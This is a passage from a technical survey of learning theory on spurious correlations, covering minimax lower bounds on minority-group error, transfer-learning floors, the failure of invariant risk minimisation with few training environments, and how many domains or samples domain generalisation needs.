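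A practitioner may also be able to avoid the assumption that the directions are random. The 99% probability is an average over all directions of μc and μs, so every learner must fail on some directions. A learner with correct prior knowledge about the core direction need not fail on the task at hand. A pretrained network supplies such knowledge because it tends to represent the shape of a bird in a few strong features before it sees any labels from the new task.

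### When the search itself is the obstacle

The barrier in this theorem is information-theoretic, so more computing power would not help a learner that must separate the data with margin γ. The problem is easy without that requirement, because the two-stage algorithm needs only averages and a search over two numbers. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite situation, in which the data determine the core direction but no fast algorithm can find it.

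The proof starts from a sparse recovery problem, in which the label depends on a high-dimensional input Z only through one hidden direction with few nonzero entries. It assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can find this direction from samples. The construction then adds one spurious coordinate to each input, equal to the label times a strength that varies between environments, plus noise. With only two environments, an exhaustive search can identify the hidden direction from a polynomial number of examples, by scoring every candidate on how well it predicts the label and how much its association with the label varies across environments. A polynomial-time algorithm that found the direction to within a constant accuracy would also solve the original problem, contradicting the assumption.

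The conclusion depends on that assumption. Zhou and colleagues motivate it with the planted clique problem, the task of finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network, which many researchers believe is hard. However, they say they do not derive the assumption from that problem. The spurious coordinate adds little to the difficulty, because a learner told which coordinate to ignore would still face the same hard search for the core feature.

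This obstacle does not arise in the Gaussian model of Wald and colleagues, because the average of y·x points partly along μc, so a learner can estimate the core direction without searching. Zhou and colleagues exclude such cases from their assumption, noting that recovery can be easy when the covariance between input and label directly reveals the hidden direction.

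## The number of minority examples as a limit on every algorithm

The barrier that Wald and colleagues describe applies only to learners that must separate their training data, but a shortage of minority examples can limit any learner, whatever its method and computing power. A single minority example is enough to solve the noise-free two-feature problem, but only because the learner already knows that one of two rules is correct. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, assume only that the data vary smoothly. They prove a lower bound on error that falls as the number of minority examples grows and, in some cases, does not depend on the number of majority examples.

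The theorems are about distributions over a single feature x between 0 and 1, not about linear classifiers. The smoothness assumption is that certain functions of x are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that each function's values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between those points.

### Excess error under two kinds of shift

The learner gets n_maj majority examples and n_min minority examples, and knows which group each one came from. Half of the test examples come from each group, so the test error lies between half the worst-group error and the full worst-group error. Excess error again means error above that of the best possible classifier, and the minimax excess risk is

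min over algorithms of (max over problems of the expected excess error).

Chatterji and colleagues bound this quantity for two classes of problem. Under label shift, the two groups are the two labels. One label is rarer in training than at test time, but examples with a given label have the same distribution in both. If the density of x for each label is 1-Lipschitz, the minimax excess risk is at least

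1/(600 n_min^(1/3)).

In the other class of problem, which they call group-covariate shift, the groups differ in how often each x occurs, but a given x has the same label probabilities in both groups. These probabilities are 1-Lipschitz functions of x. The floor also depends on the overlap τ, which is 1 minus the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of x:

1/(200 [n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ]^(1/3)).

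The number of majority examples doesn't appear in the label-shift floor, because even a learner that knows the majority density exactly has to find out whether the minority density is higher or lower than it at each x. The floor falls with the cube root of the number of minority examples, so halving it takes eight times as many. Earlier bounds lack this dependence on the minority count. One from transfer learning falls with the cube root of the total sample size, and one for classifiers with unequal error costs falls as the imbalance grows.

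The constants are too small to give a useful sample size. With a single minority example, the label-shift floor is 0.17%, so the theorem never rules out an excess error of 1%. The problems are also unusual, because two 1-Lipschitz densities on this interval overlap so much that even the best classifier has an error of at least 37.5%. Allowing slopes up to L instead of 1 would raise the floor, but only in proportion to L^(1/3).

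With more features, the floor falls much more slowly as minority examples are added. Chatterji and colleagues work in one dimension for clarity, but the same argument with d features gives a floor of order n_min^(−1/(d+2)). Halving that floor takes 2^(d+2) times as many minority examples, or 4,096 times as many for ten features.

### The overlap at which majority examples begin to help

In the lower bound for group-covariate shift, the majority examples contribute n_maj τ to the sum in brackets and the minority examples contribute n_min(2 − τ). These terms are equal when the overlap τ is 2π, where π is the minority fraction. When τ is far below 2π, adding majority examples hardly reduces the bound. The table shows this for 950 majority and 50 minority examples, where 2π is 10%.

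| Overlap τ | Minority contribution | Majority contribution | Floor on excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.108% |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 9.5 | 0.105% |
| 0.1 | 95 | 95 | 0.087% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 475 | 0.061% |
| 1 | 50 | 950 | 0.050% |

Groups in data with spurious features often do not overlap. A clear photograph in Waterbirds shows both the bird and the background, so it can belong to only one group. A learner that assumes only smoothness can therefore learn very little about waterbirds on land from photographs of waterbirds on water. It needs a further assumption, such as that a bird looks the same on either background.

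*Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018) had already established the rates at the two extremes, n_min^(−1/3) when the groups do not overlap and n^(−1/3) when they are identical, using a more complicated measure of how well data transfer. Its lower bound holds even if the learner knows the distribution of inputs in both groups, so more unlabelled data would not improve the rate. Chatterji and colleagues contributed a simple formula for all the cases in between.

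### A family of problems that differ by small bumps

The two-point method compares only two possible cases. The proof for label shift uses a much larger family of cases, in which the learner must answer a separate question for each of K intervals.

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal intervals. Within each interval, the density for each label is either flat or tilted. A tilted density has a triangular bump on one half of the interval and an equal dip on the other, each of height 1/(4K) and with sides of slope 1, the steepest allowed. With two labels and three options for each, there are 9^K problems, or about 3.5 billion for K = 10.
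2. Pick one of these problems at random. An algorithm's worst excess error over the family is at least its average, so a floor on the average is enough. Given the training data, each problem has a posterior probability. The best strategy averages each label's density over this posterior and predicts the label with the higher average at each x.
3. Someone who knew the problem would have an average error of ½ − 1/(36K). The learner loses part of this small advantage over a coin toss if the posterior leaves the direction of the tilts uncertain.
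4. Consider an interval in which the majority density is flat and the minority density is tilted. The right prediction on each half depends on the direction of the tilt. Reversing it leaves the majority distribution unchanged, so majority examples carry no information about it. The KL divergence between the two directions is at most 1/(3K³) per minority example. Two factors of 1/K come from the squared height of the bump, and one from the width of the interval.
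5. For all the minority examples together, the divergence is at most n_min/(3K³). The exponential inequality that Balanov and colleagues use then limits how reliably any method can tell the two directions apart. Counting only intervals of this kind, and assuming no avoidable errors in any other, gives a floor of exp(−n_min/(3K³))/(288K).

The last step is to choose K, the number of intervals. When K is small, the bumps are large enough for their directions to be learned from the data, so the exponential factor is tiny, whereas a large K keeps the directions hidden but makes the bumps so small that wrong guesses add little error. The best choice is K = n_min^(1/3), which makes the exponential factor exp(−1/3) and the floor about 1/(402 n_min^(1/3)). Rounding K up to a whole number leads to the 1/600 in the theorem.

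With 1,000 minority examples, K is 10, and the best classifier has an average error of 49.7%, 0.28 percentage points better than a coin toss. The proof shows that every algorithm must lose at least 9% of that advantage. The bound on the KL divergence is about eight times the true value, which is close to 1/(24K³). Using the true value and half as many intervals would double the lower bound on excess error without changing the exponent.

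The exponent of 1/3 comes from the large family of problems, in which the tilts are independent and the learner has to determine each one from the few examples in its own interval. If there were only two problems, with every tilt reversed between them, the learner could pool evidence from all the intervals, and the floor would fall like n_min^(−1/2). Two problems that differed in a single interval would give an even lower floor, of order n_min^(−2/3), because confusing them would cause errors only in that interval.

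The proof for group-covariate shift places the bumps in the label probabilities instead. The majority group has density 2 − τ on the left half of the range and τ on the right half, and the minority group has the reverse. An interval on the right therefore contains about [n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ]/K training examples, so the lower bound depends on the overlap between the groups.

### Why subsampling attains the rate

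To show that the rate is attainable, Chatterji and colleagues analyse a simple classifier that subsamples the majority group at random, divides the range of x into K bins, and predicts the most common label in each bin.

This method has two sources of error. The best prediction can change within a bin, which adds an error of order at most 1/K. The vote in a bin can also be wrong by chance, because each bin contains only about 2n_min/K examples, and this adds an error of order √(K/n_min). At K = n_min^(1/3), both terms are of order n_min^(−1/3), the same rate as the lower bound. With 1,000 minority examples and 10 bins, each term is 0.1, ignoring constants.

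Subsampling is therefore minimax optimal up to a constant factor under label shift, and under group-covariate shift when the overlap is small. This justification differs from the one for maximum-margin classifiers, where subsampling removes an advantage of using the spurious feature. Other methods can also work well. For example, weighting the votes would correct the imbalance without discarding any examples.

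The constant factor can matter in practice. Under label shift, exact knowledge of the majority density roughly halves the variance of the comparison in each bin. Unlimited majority data would therefore help the binning classifier about as much as doubling the minority sample, lowering its error by about 21%. Subsampling wastes more data when the overlap is large. With the 950 and 50 examples in the table and identical groups, it discards 90% of the useful data, which raises the error by a factor of about 2.2 if constants are ignored.

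Generating artificial minority examples can't overcome the lower bound if the generator learns only from the same training set, because the generator is then part of the algorithm. The upper bounds in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) are consistent with this. For a rare class with N₁ examples, the paper bounds the excess error by two terms: the error that balanced data would give, and an error that depends on how well the generator matches the rare class. When the existing rare examples are simply resampled, N₁ determines the second term. SMOTE, a popular method that creates new examples near existing ones, adds a term of order N₁^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. With 1,000 rare examples and ten features, N₁^(−1/d) is about 0.5. The paper gives similar guarantees for subsampling, up to logarithmic factors.

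*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies the gap between two groups' true positive rates. The method adds synthetic examples until every combination of group and label is equally common. As the real sample grows and the generator improves, the gap approaches that of a classifier trained on truly balanced data. The rate of convergence matches a minimax lower bound up to logarithmic factors and the generator's error.

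### Classes of limited complexity

A learner that assumes only smoothness has to learn the labels separately in every interval. A learner restricted to a class of finite VC dimension V, such as linear classifiers on a fixed number of features, has far less to learn. Bounds for this case come from transfer learning, which uses plentiful data from a source task (here, the majority group) to learn a target task with little data (the minority group).

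Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, measure how well source data transfer by an exponent ρ. It is the smallest number for which

(excess error on the target)^ρ ≤ C × (excess error on the source)

holds for every classifier in the class, with some constant C. For V of at least 9 and the least favourable label noise, every algorithm has an excess target error of at least the order of

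min{(V/n_maj)^(1/(2ρ)), (V/n_min)^(1/2)}

on some problem, with probability at least 2%. As the noise becomes more benign, the exponents approach 1/ρ and 1. Halving the minority term therefore takes between two and four times as many minority examples, not eight.

The value of majority examples depends on ρ. If ρ = 1, they are as useful as minority ones, up to constants. If ρ = 2 and both groups are equally noisy, 10,000 majority examples are worth about 100 minority ones. If some classifier is perfect on the majority group but poor on the minority group, such as one that uses only a noise-free spurious feature, no finite ρ exists and only the minority term remains.

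Overlap matters much less for such classes. Hanneke and Kpotufe give an example in which the inputs of the two groups lie on spheres of different sizes, as if one camera recorded every image at twice the brightness. No input occurs in both groups, but a linear classifier through the origin has the same error on each, so ρ = 1.

Their algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors without knowing ρ. It picks the classifier with the lowest error on the source data among those that are close to the best on the target data. Someone who knew ρ could do about as well by ignoring the less informative dataset, but it is hard to tell from the data which one that is. Choosing by accuracy on held-out target examples can give a much slower convergence rate when the source sample is large.

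### Floors for linear models

Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning*, prove a floor for linear regression in which the source and target tasks can have different weights. They measure the distance Δ between the tasks by the root-mean-square difference between their correct predictions on target inputs. Let D be roughly the number of weights, at least 20, and let σ² be the variance of the label noise. If source and target inputs have the same covariance, the floor on the excess squared error has three regimes:

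- If Δ² is at least 0.69σ²D/n_min, the floor is σ²D/(256 n_min), however many source examples there are.
- At smaller positive distances, unlimited source data still leave a floor, which is close to Δ²/100 when Δ is small.
- If Δ² is below σ²D/(2025(n_maj + n_min)), the floor is of order σ²D/(n_maj + n_min), so source and target examples are equally useful.

The proof again uses many alternatives, here sets of weights that are well separated from each other. Fano's inequality shows that identifying one of N alternatives requires information of order log N. Because N can grow exponentially with D, the required sample grows in proportion to D. If the tasks are allowed to be far apart, all the alternatives can share the same source weights, and source examples then don't help distinguish them. In the proof of Chatterji and colleagues, the flat majority density likewise prevents majority examples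 from distinguishing the alternatives.

In 2020 simulations with 50 target examples, adding source data steadily lowered the target error when the source and target tasks were close, but the error eventually stopped falling when they were far apart.

*A Class of Geometric Structures in Transfer Learning* (2022) gives a formula that shows where this happens. Suppose the target data measure one weight with variance v_min, the source data measure their own version of it with variance v_maj, and the two versions may differ by up to b. The minimax squared error for that weight is of order

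1/(1/v_min + 1/(b² + v_maj)),

with upper and lower bounds that differ by a factor of about 26. Unlimited source data reduce v_maj to zero, but b² remains. If each target example has noise variance 1 and b = 0.1, any amount of source data is worth at most 100 target examples.

*Statistical Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning in Linear Binary Classification*, by Mousavi Kalan, Soltanolkotabi and Avestimehr, assumes normally distributed inputs with d features and logistic label noise. The error is the probability that the learned classifier disagrees with the best one, which equals the angle between their weight vectors divided by 180 degrees. The distance between two tasks is likewise the angle between the weight vectors of their best classifiers. With n_min minority and n_maj majority examples, the lower bound on the error is of order d/n_min when the tasks are far apart and d/(n_maj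 + n_min) when they are very close.

The lower bound for distant tasks can be strengthened. The KL divergence between the distributions for two directions separated by a small angle is of the order of the angle squared, so Fano's inequality supports a lower bound on the disagreement of order √(d/n_min) when n_min exceeds d. At this rate, halving the disagreement takes four times as many minority examples.

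Groups with a spurious feature are far apart by this measure. In the Gaussian model, the best direction is μc + μs for the majority group and μc − μs for the minority group. When the two features are equally strong, these directions are at right angles and the distance is 0.5. When the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature, the angle is 127 degrees and the distance is 0.70. In an experiment on separating clocks from ambulances, the distance between a classifier for sketches and one for clip art was 0.35.

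These floors assume only that the target weights are within distance Δ of the source weights. The problem is easier if the learner knows more, for example that only one known direction changes sign between the groups. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) also proves a minimax floor for linear regression with two groups, and it separates how much a group's error counts from how much data is available about that group. Reweighting changes only how much the error counts.

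### Adding dogs, adding cats

Chatterji and colleagues tested the prediction about minority examples on CIFAR-10 images. They began with 2,500 images of cats and 500 of dogs. They used 80% of these for training and the rest for validation, and tested on 1,000 images of each animal. They trained convolutional networks with two reweighted losses and early stopping, then added images of one or both animals.

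Adding only dogs, the minority class, raised test accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Adding only cats changed it little and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original ratio of 5 to 1 gave less than 2 points more than adding the dogs alone. The results were similar for two other losses, including group DRO.

Adding dogs also makes the classes more balanced, so this comparison can't separate the effect of balance from the effect of more minority data. The runs that kept the 5 to 1 ratio are more informative because accuracy rose without any change in balance. Still, the experiment uses only one pair of classes, has no deliberate spurious feature, and does not test the cube-root rate.

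Chatterji and colleagues also compiled published results for subsampling and the best competing method. The CIFAR rows give accuracy on balanced test data, and the others give worst-group accuracy. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

| Dataset (results from 2019 and 2022) | Best competing method | Subsampling |
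|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, imbalanced | 87.8% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, imbalanced | 59.5% | 53.1% |
| CelebA | 86.9% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | 87.6% | 89.1% |
| CivilComments | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| MultiNLI | 78.0% | 68.9% |

The differences on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments are within the reported margins of error. MultiNLI is the clearest exception, with group DRO 9.1 points ahead, possibly because the majority examples help a model learn about sentence meaning in general, which is useful in every group. This is consistent with the minimax theorem, which covers the worst smooth problem, because real tasks can have more structure.

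Later studies still favour balanced data in many cases. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a software library for testing robustness to changes in data source, reviews evidence that subsampling and reweighting remain competitive on common benchmarks. It also cites a 2024 finding that fine-tuning a pretrained model on a small balanced dataset can make it significantly more robust than fine-tuning it on a large imbalanced one.

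## Too few training environments to tell core from spurious features

More minority examples reduce the lower bounds proved by Chatterji and colleagues, but some failures persist even with unlimited data. A learner that doesn't know which features are spurious can compare several environments and keep the features whose relation to the label never changes. With too few environments, some combinations of spurious features also have the same relation to the label in every environment.

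### What invariant risk minimisation looks for

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is usually implemented as a penalty on the training loss, but it was first formulated as a constrained problem. The learner chooses a representation, which turns each input into a list of features, and a single linear classifier that uses those features. It minimises the average loss over the training environments, on the condition that no other classifier on the same representation would do better in any of them. The best weight for a spurious feature normally differs between environments, so the hope is that only core features can meet this condition.

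Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study invariant risk minimization (IRM) in a Gaussian model with unlimited examples from every environment. For label y, the core features have the same mean yμc everywhere. The d_spu spurious features have mean yμₑ, where μₑ varies across environments e and can point in any direction. The learner sees a linear mixture of all these features, from which it could in principle recover each one. With m environments and a linear representation, IRM finds the best core-only classifier if m > d_spu, apart from degenerate cases. If m ≤ d_spu, it relies on spurious features.

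When the noise is the same in every environment, the threshold follows from counting equations. The best logistic weight on a single Gaussian feature is twice its mean divided by its variance. A combination of spurious features with weights v therefore meets IRM's condition if v·μₑ equals the same number k in every environment. With m environments, this gives m linear equations in d_spu + 1 unknowns, the entries of v and k. A nonzero solution always exists when m ≤ d_spu. If the vectors μₑ are also linearly independent, there is a solution with k above zero, so the combination predicts the label. In the model of Wald and colleagues, every spurious mean is a multiple of one direction, so two environments with different θ are enough.

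Suppose the data have one core feature of strength 1 and two spurious features, all with noise variance 1. The spurious strengths are (2, 0) in the first training environment and (0, 2) in the second. The sum of the two spurious features then has mean 2y in both environments.

| Classifier | Error in both training environments | Error in a new environment with spurious strengths (−2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
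| Core feature only | 16% | 16% |
| Sum of the spurious features | 7.9% | 92% |
| All three features, equal weights | 4.2% | 72% |

The last classifier meets IRM's condition and has the lowest loss on the pooled data, so IRM and ordinary training both choose it. Adding the new environment to the training set would solve the problem, because the only v with the same v·μₑ in all three environments is zero.

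Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, as in this example, a classifier using only spurious features can have a lower training loss than the best core-only classifier whenever m ≤ d_spu. The core-only classifier is a stationary point of the IRM objective, so small changes to it bring no first-order improvement, but training can still select a different classifier that scores better. Related methods have the same weakness. In the example, the loss is the same in both environments, so the V-REx penalty is zero.

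Even more than d_spu training environments may not be enough if the input is a nonlinear mixture of the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear predictor that nearly minimises the penalised objective and almost always agrees with the core-only classifier on the training distribution. This predictor behaves like an ordinarily trained classifier in an environment whose spurious means are far enough from those seen in training, and its accuracy there is close to zero if the correlations reverse. To prevent this, the training environments would have to roughly cover the range of possible environments.

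### A floor for every algorithm

No algorithm could reliably avoid the failure in the linear example, because the training data are also consistent with a second world. In that world, the sum of the two spurious features is the core feature, and the feature of strength 1 is spurious but happens to have had the same strength in both training environments. Suppose a new environment reverses either the sum or the feature of strength 1, whichever is spurious, and makes the difference between the two summed features pure noise. The new environment in one world is the same as in the other with the labels swapped, so any classifier's error rates in the two add up to 1. At least one of those error rates is therefore one half or more, however many training examples the learner has.

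This is the two-world argument again, with a missing environment in place of a missing minority example. The same construction works for one core feature and any m ≤ d_spu linearly independent spurious means.

The linear growth in the number of environments depends on how freely the spurious features can vary. Yining Chen and colleagues (2022) showed that on the order of log d environments can be enough under other assumptions about how the data are generated. *A Constrained Bayesian Approach to Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) cites this result as a contrast to its own.

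### A spurious combination that looks stable

Rosenfeld and colleagues give the learner unlimited data, whereas Wang and colleagues study what it can learn from a finite sample. In Wang and colleagues' model, each of m environments has a random spurious mean vector with d_spu independent normal entries of variance τs². The spurious features have noise variance σs², and the core features behave the same way in every environment. Using the sum of the m mean vectors as weights combines the spurious features into a single feature.

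This combination predicts the label well in every training environment. The mean vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the total has almost the same dot product, about τs²d_spu, with each of the m vectors. The noise in the combination has a standard deviation of about σsτs√(m·d_spu). Its error is therefore close to

Q((τs/σs)√(d_spu/m)),

which vanishes when m is far below both d_spu and d_spu(τs/σs)². In a new environment with its own random mean vector, the average error is 50%.

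A learner could try to detect the combination by testing whether its relation to the label differs between environments. Lemma 1 of Wang and colleagues limits what such a test can achieve with n examples from each environment. The proof reduces the problem to a two-sample test.

1. Let P1 be the distribution of the real data, with n examples from each of the m environments. Let P0 be the distribution if all m samples came from just one of these environments. Under P0 the combination has the same relation to the label throughout, so a good test should accept it as core. Under P1 it should reject it.
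2. By Le Cam's inequality, the test's two error probabilities add up to at least 1 − TV(P0, P1).
3. Given the label, the combination is normal with the same variance in every environment, so the KL divergence between two environments depends only on how far apart its means are relative to that variance.
4. For at least one choice of the environment in P0, Wang and colleagues bound the total divergence over the m environments by 256m/(σs²d_spu) for one example from each. This holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−m/18) over the random mean vectors. With n examples from each environment, the bound is n times as large.

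They conclude that when n is far below σs²d_spu/m, a test that rarely rejects true core features will also rarely reject this spurious combination.

The last line of the proof puts the sum of the two error probabilities at 1 − 256nm/(σs²d_spu) or more, which omits a square root. Pinsker's inequality gives

1 − √(128nm/(σs²d_spu)).

For d_spu = 1,000,000, m = 5 and σs = 1, the published formula gives 0.87 at 100 examples per environment, and the corrected one gives 0.75. Both fall to one half at about 390 examples and approach 1 as n shrinks, so the omission doesn't change the conclusion. But σs²d_spu/m is 200,000 here, about 512 times as large as 390. The probability guarantee is also weak, at 24% for m = 5, and reaches 95% only at 54 environments.

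### A second correction and what remains of the lemma

A different slip in the supplement of Wang and colleagues matters more. One inequality limits how far the dot products of the mean vectors stray from their expected values, and it uses the scale τs√d_spu where the correct one is τs²d_spu. With the right scale, the bound on the total KL divergence becomes

256mτs²/σs²,

which no longer shrinks as d_spu grows. It equals the published bound only if τs² = 1/d_spu. In the example, the spurious combination then has an error of about 33% in the training environments, so it is a mediocre predictor. If τs = 1 instead, its error is practically zero, but its mean typically differs between two environments by 1.4 standard deviations. About a dozen examples from each would reveal that.

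The conclusion still holds in a weaker form, because an intermediate τs can make the combination both accurate and hard to detect. Its error is small if (τs/σs)² is well above m/d_spu, and the environments look alike if (τs/σs)² is well below 1/(nm). Both are possible when n is far below d_spu/m². In the example, this threshold is 40,000 instead of 200,000.

The next table shows the largest number of examples per environment for which a test's two error probabilities must add up to at least one half. The middle column uses the proof's constant of 256. The last column uses the average KL divergence between two environments, which is about τs²/σs² per example by direct calculation.

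| Error of the spurious combination in training | Limit from the proof's constant | Limit from the average divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 390 | 125,000 |
| 16% | 78 | 25,000 |
| 5% | 28 | 9,200 |
| 1% | 14 | 4,600 |

A learner with 9,000 examples from each environment could thus have no reliable way to reject a spurious combination with a 5% error in favor of a core feature with a 16% error. Wang and colleagues point out that no amount of data from these environments would help if the mean vectors were exactly orthogonal and equally long.

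The lemma covers a test that checks one given combination using only the combination's values, the core features and the labels. A real learner must also search for stable features, which is harder. Because it estimates them from limited data, even the core features it finds will look slightly unstable, and its test must tolerate that. Wang and colleagues expect this to raise the number of examples needed well above the lemma's threshold.

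### How many domains are enough

These results are for Gaussian data. Researchers who prove bounds for general classes of classifiers usually call environments "domains". In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) bound the number of domains. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) bound the number of labelled examples across all domains, and in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) bounds the number of examples per domain.

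| Work | What it counts | What the learner is promised | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwork, Hu and Shao | Training domains, sampled at random | Error at most τ on all but a share γ of new domains from the same source | Within a squared logarithm, but the lower bound uses a stricter error limit and a slightly larger family of domains |
| Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu | Labelled examples over k arbitrary domains | On any new domain, error at most ε above that of the worst classifier that did well on the training domains | Within logarithmic factors for the hardest class of a given VC dimension |
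| Zheng | Examples per domain | Small average excess loss on the training domains | No lower bound |

Dwork, Hu and Shao assume that some classifier in the class has an error of at most about τ − α on every domain. A core-only classifier would be an example. Their central quantity, the domain shattering dimension G, is the size of the largest set of domains that the class can shatter. A set is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two parts, some classifier in the class has an error below τ − α on the first part and above τ on the second. Low error on some domains in a shattered set therefore does not guarantee low error on the others.

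The learner minimises the highest error on any training domain, much as group DRO does with groups. After n domains, the share of new domains on which the error exceeds τ is at most of order (G log²n + log(1/δ))/n, where δ is the allowed failure probability. Minimising the average error instead can fail, because the learner would then choose a classifier with no errors on half of the domains and 50% error on the rest over one with 30% error everywhere.

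The lower bound again relies on pairs of worlds. Each shattered domain has a counterpart made mostly of examples that every classifier in the class gets right. The rest of the counterpart, a share of (τ − α)/(1 − τ), consists of examples from the original domain with reversed labels. For τ = 30% and α = 10%, that share is 29%, and any classifier has an error of at least 22% on either the original or its counterpart.

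The proof then assigns probability 1 − 4γ to a domain with only easy examples and divides the remaining 4γ equally among G positions, each occupied at random by a shattered domain or its counterpart. A learner can only guess about positions it hasn't seen, and it must see about half of the G positions to succeed. This requires at least G/(16γ) training domains, or 125 for G = 100 and γ = 5%. Rare domains play the role that minority examples played earlier, so the requirement grows as 1/γ, just as the earlier one grew as 1/π.

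In this example, the lower bound rules out errors below 22% and the upper bound guarantees an error of at most 30%, which leaves a gap of 8 percentage points. The added counterparts are also necessary for a general result, because if the original domains had no inputs in common, one fixed classifier could be the best on all of them, and a learner could output it without seeing any data, however large G is.

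G is at most of order V log(1/α) for a class of VC dimension V. Linear classifiers through the origin on d features have V = d, so for fixed α and γ, a number of domains proportional to d is enough, up to logarithmic factors. This resembles the threshold for IRM, but the guarantee is weaker because it covers only most domains from the same source, whereas IRM above its threshold protects against any new spurious mean. If a correlation rarely reverses in domains from that source, the learned classifier may still depend on it.

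### When someone else chooses the domains

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu drop the assumption of random domains and assume only that some classifier in the class has an error of at most α on each of the k training domains. Their benchmark set contains every classifier with an error of at most β on all of these domains, where β is above α. The learner has to do about as well on any new domain as the worst member of this set. If all the training data come from θ = 1, the set can include a classifier that relies on the spurious feature, and the guarantee then allows the learner to do about as badly as that classifier. The guarantee is useful only when every such classifier has an error above β on at least one training domain.

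With V again the VC dimension, the number of labelled examples required is, up to logarithmic factors,

k(V + log(1/δ))·β/(β − α)².

For α = 10%, β = 20%, V = 50 and k = 100 domains, the requirement is about 100,000, ignoring constants and the small term in δ. If the benchmark set also includes classifiers that exceed β on a share γ of the domains, 1/γ replaces k. At γ = 5%, the requirement is about 20,000 regardless of the number of domains.

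The factor k comes from a construction that closely resembles a spurious feature. Each classifier in the class outputs the value of one binary feature. One classifier has 10% error on all 100 domains. Each of the others has 10% error on 99 domains and 25% on the remaining one, and the same number of classifiers have 25% error on each domain. Averaged over all domains, each of these classifiers has 10.15% error, almost the same as the first classifier.

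Only examples from the domain where a classifier is weak can rule it out, so the learner has to sample every domain thoroughly. With M classifiers to exclude per domain, it needs on the order of log M·β/(β − α)² examples from each. In the new domain, the one good feature determines the labels. Any other feature agrees with it on only half of the inputs, so the learner must identify the good feature exactly. In the relaxed version, a classifier with a single weak domain can stay in the benchmark set, which makes most of this sampling unnecessary.

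Performing well on only the k training domains takes far fewer examples, a number that grows like k + V. The extra examples are needed to rule out classifiers that might fail on other domains. However, the lower bound is for the hardest class of VC dimension V, and it doesn't establish that the class of all linear classifiers needs as many examples.

The relaxed result also reduces the number of labelled examples needed to learn from random domains. With fixed error limits and γ, the total number grows in proportion to V, whereas the method of Dwork, Hu and Shao needs that many from each domain. The number of domains still depends on G, and the share of new domains on which the classifier does badly can be larger by γ.

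Zheng takes an upper bound on the loss and solves for the number of examples per domain at an excess loss of ε. This number falls like 1/m towards a fixed minimum as the number of domains m grows. For losses between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the falling part is about 600/m. This method can show how many examples are enough, but not that fewer would fail. The derivation also drops a positive term, though doubling the stated number makes up for that.

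The fixed minimum is therefore not a proven requirement. For the relaxed goal of Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, the average number of examples needed per domain falls towards zero as domains are added. Zheng's bound for new domains also includes a term for how much they differ from the training domains, and adding more domains or examples is not guaranteed to reduce it. That term would reflect a spurious correlation that reverses in the new domains.

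### Labelled examples from the new environment

When there are too few training environments, Wang and colleagues suggest labelling a handful of examples from the environment where the classifier will be used. Just adding these to the training data works poorly. In their illustration, each training environment has 100,000 examples, and the core classifier does one percentage point worse on them than a spurious one. A standard Bayesian update then needs about 1,000 new examples before it favours the core classifier, even if the spurious one gets almost everything wrong in the new environment.

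Their method uses the training data only to rule out classifiers whose error exceeds a chosen threshold in any training environment. It treats the remaining classifiers as equally plausible and uses the new examples to choose among them. In the illustration, a few new examples are enough. The threshold must be high enough to keep the core classifier, so setting it requires a rough idea of how accurate that classifier can be.

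In 2023 experiments on coloured digits with 10% of labels flipped, ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 82.4% in unseen environments. Using eight labelled images from the new environment raised this to 87.0%, while fitting the network's last layer to those eight images alone gave 85.7%. With 32 images, the two methods were about equally accurate. On PACS, a set of images in four visual styles, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.4% with 16 labelled images and to 90.3% with 256.

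Wang and colleagues also analyse a linear regression version, in which each training environment reduces the number of spurious dimensions that the new examples must determine by about 0.69. Their theorem assumes at least three times as many new examples as features, so it doesn't cover the case where they present the method as most useful, when there are far fewer new examples than spurious features.

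In the worst case, a small labelled sample from the new domain does not reduce the amount of training data needed. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that their lower bound holds, up to constants, until that sample has on the order of (V + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, which is enough to learn from the new domain alone. For V = 50 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 5,000 examples. This is compatible with the gains Wang and colleagues found from eight or 16 images. They adapted only the last layer of a network that had already learned useful features, while the lower bound is for the least favourable class of classifiers.
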